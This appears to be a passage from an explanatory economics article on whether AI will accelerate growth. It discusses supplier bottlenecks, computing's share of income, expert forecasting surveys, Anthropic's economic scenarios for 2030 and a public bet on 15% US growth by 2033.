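Firms, like consumers, may need several things to improve together. An electric car, for example, needs better batteries as well as better software. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, who found in American historical data that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed overall productivity growth.

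*Bottlenecks* (2023) finds that productivity grew more slowly in industries where some suppliers improved quickly and others did not improve than in industries whose suppliers all improved at similar rates. It estimates that American manufacturing productivity would have grown about twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if suppliers' progress had been no more uneven than in 1977–1987. The estimate relies on correlations between industries, so some other change during the period might explain part of the difference. But it suggests that if only software improved very fast, many firms could still be held back by their other suppliers.

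A different study casts doubt on whether more ideas would raise output at all. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth was weak. Bloom and colleagues would attribute this to ideas becoming harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, describes newer research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who followed American firms for more than four decades. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per dollar of research as they used to, and that firms with more ideas still grow faster. But the growth common to all firms, however many ideas they have, has weakened.

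The think tank suggests possible causes, including an ageing population, regulation and the slower spread of ideas from leading firms to the rest. More AI researchers would not directly remove any of these. However, the study measures ideas partly by counting patents, and a patent today may be worth less than one in 1980. Firms can also grow by taking customers from rivals, so ideas could help each firm as much as ever while adding less to the economy. The results therefore challenge Bloom and colleagues less than they first appear to.

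### Cheaper computing and the economy

Computing is the best historical comparison for AI labour, because its price has fallen enormously over decades and nearly every industry uses it. If the doubling of transistors every two years is a rough measure, the price of computing falls by a factor of about 33,000 over 30 years. As with shirts on Baumol's island, computing's contribution to growth is roughly its share of income multiplied by its rate of improvement, which is about 35% a year on this measure.

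Owners of computers received about 3.7% of private-sector income before the dot-com boom, according to Jones and Tonetti. The table shows how this share would have changed over 30 years with different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else.

| σ | Computing's share after 30 years | Gain in output in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
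| 1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 1.1 | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 30% |

The actual share is now about 3.0%, which corresponds to a σ of 0.98 and a gain of about 1% a year. That estimate is probably much too high, because it would be half of all growth in American income per person. Whatever the exact figure, if computing's share of income is steady and its price falls steadily, its contribution to growth is steady too, so computing could become 33,000 times cheaper without the economy growing any faster at the end of the period than at the beginning.

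New uses for computers helped keep their share of income from falling, so a forecast for AI depends on whether people find new uses for it as quickly. Even a σ of 1.1 would have more than doubled computing's share.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was nearing a point after which better computing and AI would make growth accelerate sharply. This could happen if information and ordinary inputs are good substitutes. The economy would then use more and more information capital, such as computers and software, in place of labour. Nordhaus derived several signs that should appear as the economy approached that point, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for owners of capital and a rising share of information capital in total capital.

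Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of his tests came out negative. Capital's share of income and information's share of capital had both risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still have been many decades away.

The newest data cover two of these signs. Productivity growth over the past year was close to its long-run average, which is still evidence against a singularity. But workers' share of output in American business fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. We would expect such a fall if machines were replacing people, but the share had been falling since long before ChatGPT, and a jump in profits unrelated to automation can also lower it.

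More basically, past data only show how the economy responds when machines get better at a limited set of tasks. Computers took over calculation and record-keeping but left most tasks to people, so computing could become almost free without removing the need for workers. The data can't show what would happen if AI began to do the remaining tasks.

### A limit or a delay?

New technologies take time to spread, and firms often have to reorganise before they benefit. In the early years, an effect that will stay small can therefore look the same as one that will become large. Suppose AI raises output in one economy by a total of 2%, spread evenly over 15 years, while in another the gain doubles every year. If both have gained 0.4% after three years, their gains continue as follows:

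| Years since AI arrived | Output gain with a firm limit | Output gain after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 6 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 12.8% |

ChatGPT is now four years old, and in the fourth year of this example the two economies differ by about 0.3% of output. The revision to American business output for the third quarter of 2026 was about the same size, so it would be hard to tell the two economies apart from national totals alone, though it would be easy two years later.

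People spend little time using AI, which is some evidence for a delay, because a tool that executives use for 1.5 hours a week can't yet have changed much. But firms may use it so little because it can't do most of their work, which would be closer to a limit. Carollo and colleagues think a delay is the better explanation and expect large, lasting effects on productivity. Their data on output don't yet show such effects, so this expectation rests on their judgement of the technology.

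More detailed figures could give an earlier answer. Soto and colleagues suggest tracking whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, and whether firms that invest heavily in AI become more productive. Data on how firms use AI in research would also help. According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues found that firms use it relatively little in research and development, although this could be one of its main routes to long-term growth. Until firms use it more in research, national statistics will mostly reflect AI's help with ordinary work and spending on data centres, and will provide little evidence of how output responds to faster research.

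## Forecasts, expert surveys and a bet

National statistics can't yet show how output responds to faster research, so any answer now has to rely on forecasts. Many of these combine a prediction of how fast AI will improve with a prediction of how much that will raise economic output. If a forecaster expects slow growth, readers can't tell from the growth figure alone whether the forecaster doubts that AI will improve quickly or that it will raise output much.

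### How fast will AI improve?

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about both in a pilot survey. The 18 participants were eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments but no special knowledge of AI. The main question concerned effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow in some two-year period before 2029 by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require growth at three times the earlier rate.

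The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that physical computing was unlikely to accelerate greatly and that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up.

Participants then assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The experts may have expected such systems anyway, or seen other obstacles to faster progress, and the median of eight answers can easily stay much the same even if some of them change. But the experts thought a tripling was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

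These forecasts are more than a year old. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, which makes a tripling seem more likely. However, that finding uses a different measure and base period and covers only one company.

Forecasts from formal models can shift by years when their builders change an assumption. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that AI will take over all coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, which accompanied its scenario AI 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this shift more to better modelling of AI's help with research than to new evidence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses fewer assumptions. Its forecast date depends most on how quickly AI takes over research tasks and how fast software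 improvements get harder to find.

### What researchers expect from more labour

AI researchers should know better than outside forecasters what extra help would achieve, but very few of them have been surveyed about it. In late 2024, four researchers at leading companies estimated that AI had sped up their companies' overall progress by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2. The sixfold gain that Davidson cites from having only the best colleagues is an estimate based on responses from eight people.

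Forecasters also need to know how far progress would slow with a tenth of the experimental compute. In the CES formula with equal weights, the pace falls to 32% of today's if σ is 1, to 24% if σ is 0.71 and to 18% if σ is 0.5. A handful of researchers answering from intuition probably can't tell these three cases apart.

Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* considered a much larger change, in which a company replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and so has 900 times the labour. They expected experiments to become a bottleneck, and thought overall progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast. In the CES formula, a twofold gain implies a σ of about 0.5, and a twentyfold gain implies about 0.93. The interviews therefore support the idea of a bottleneck but don't settle most of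 the dispute over its strength.

An older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covered more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named talent than computing power as important to their projects. If talent is scarce, extra AI labour would help at first, but the survey doesn't show how soon it would stop helping.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The most detailed recent projections of output are in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute. It describes three scenarios for the American economy at the start of 2030 but does not assign them probabilities.

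| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI performs or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Stock of machines and buildings, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
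| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows are assumptions, and the rest follow from the model. The gain in efficiency is roughly AI's share of tasks times the gain on each task (in natural logs) times labour's 60% share of income. In the extreme scenario this gives 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 0.14, and the exact figure is 13%. GDP rises by much more because automation makes machines more profitable and firms install more of them.

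This expansion relies on capital being easy to supply. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a more generous supply than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They defend this because much of the new capital is computing equipment, which investors around the world finance and builders can finish in a year or two. But some gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive, so the assumption may be too optimistic for the extreme scenario.

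Faster research contributes almost nothing. In the model, research receives roughly the same share of GDP with or without AI, so a 32% rise in GDP raises research spending by 32%. That would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but the gain by 2030 is only 0.6%. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably too low, because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other.

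Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the scenarios, says that self-improving AI systems would probably drive the extreme one. The paper assumes a 123% productivity gain that already includes any such improvement, so the scenarios can't be used to test whether faster AI research would raise output.

They include only one of the possible limits on demand. With σ at 0.5, spending shifts towards tasks that AI hasn't made cheap. But the model leaves out the possibility that job losses reduce spending and so cause more job losses. This feedback would matter most in the extreme scenario, where nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, calls this a supply-side approach and objects that few such studies address what people would want the extra productivity for.

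Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. The median answers imply an economy close to the substantial scenario, partly because all the model inputs that the survey didn't cover came from that scenario. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

### Growth forecasts from economists and AI companies

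Public predictions vary much more widely. Moll and Imas collect several from people in the AI industry and suggest asking how much richer we would be in 15 years if each came true.

| Source | Annual growth | Output after 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moll and Imas's baseline | 4–5% | 1.8–2.1 times today's |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–15% | 4–8 times |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | 30% or more | At least 51 times |
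| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 100% | 33,000 times |

Amodei and Aschenbrenner described what AI could do, and Douglas advised people to allow for doublings in the 2030s, but none of the three gave a probability. Moll and Imas say that they aren't making a forecast either. After experimenting with *GATE*, researchers at Epoch AI now think explosive growth could occur in a wider range of scenarios than they had expected. They also say that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks to lower a model's growth predictions may be forcing the result they want.

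Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked what would happen if AI advanced rapidly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, and can compress years of research into months or days.

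| Group | Overall forecast, 2045–49 | If AI advances rapidly, 2025–29 | If AI advances rapidly, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

These are median forecasts of annual GDP growth. The figures for 2025–29 are little guide to the effects of such powerful AI, because it need not exist until the end of 2030. The last column is more useful, since firms would by then have had at least 14 years to adopt the technology. Even so, the median economist expects growth only about a percentage point faster than today's, and no group's median is near 10%. Economists most often explained this by the slow spread of new technology, and also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They were far from certain, and the median range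 they gave an 80% chance of containing the true figure was 1% to 7%.

### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating the sources of variation in the economists' forecasts. For growth in 2045–49, about 80% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario accounted for 19.4%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3%.

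The 0.3% is less surprising than it looks. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% raises a growth forecast by only 0.13 points. For people who expect rapid progress to add ten points, the same change would raise the forecast by 1.3 points. The result is therefore better evidence about why these economists differ from one another than about why they differ from Amodei.

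The gap between groups is more relevant to that comparison. Given the same description of AI, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% and economists expected 3.5%, which suggests a real disagreement about the economy. But the description covers both software and robots, and participants who deviated from it usually assumed faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics. Some people in the industry may also expect AI to advance well beyond the rapid scenario.

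METR's pilot had a similar result. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when participants assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI progress. The superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent such changes. However, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could match people at almost everything, and the superforecasters were split on this, so the two groups weren't always assuming equally capable AI.

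Both surveys have problems with selection and incentives. METR's participants were few and not representative. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and got 121 usable responses, from people willing to spend about eight hours on a questionnaire. They paid respondents by the hour and gave prizes for good explanations, not for accuracy. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to those rates. AI executives have a different incentive, since high expectations help them raise money.

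Vague questions can hide disagreement. The Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would cause a "substantial increase" in growth in income per person over ten years. An economist who expects growth of 3% and one who expects 15% could both agree that it would.

### A bet on 15% growth

Moll's bet avoids this vagueness. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the parties agreed in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The bet uses the BEA's official series and counts only humans in the population.

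The fast-growth side wins as soon as the BEA publishes a qualifying figure. Otherwise it loses when the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 appears, probably in early 2034. If a quarter's figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the BEA's third estimate for that quarter determines whether it qualifies, and later revisions don't change the result.

The philosopher William MacAskill has staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. In two parallel bets, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. All the amounts rise with consumer prices. At these odds the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20%, but this needn't be anyone's estimate. If MacAskill thought the chance was 40% and Moll thought it was 2%, both would expect to gain. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) treats the disagreement as genuine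 and sides with Moll.

MacAskill would narrowly win the bet under Anthropic's extreme scenario. The scenario's 15.4% growth rate is logarithmic, equivalent to an ordinary increase of 16.6%, or about 16.3% per person if the population grows as fast as the model's workforce.

A win for MacAskill would refute the claim that weak links or a lack of buyers must keep growth below 15% for many years. It wouldn't show that faster research caused the growth, because in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, adding machines and AI workers is enough to produce even faster growth.

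A win for Moll would settle less. If growth reached 12% a year, he would win the bet, but his and Imas's view that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely would be wrong. If growth stayed at 3%, the reason could be disappointing AI, slow adoption, weak demand or benefits that GDP misses. A second bet on AI progress, perhaps using METR's question about effective compute, would at least show whether AI had disappointed.

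In an earlier bet, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins if, by the start of 2043, either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in a single year. The energy condition partly addresses the measurement problem, because energy use could show a physical boom that GDP statistics missed.
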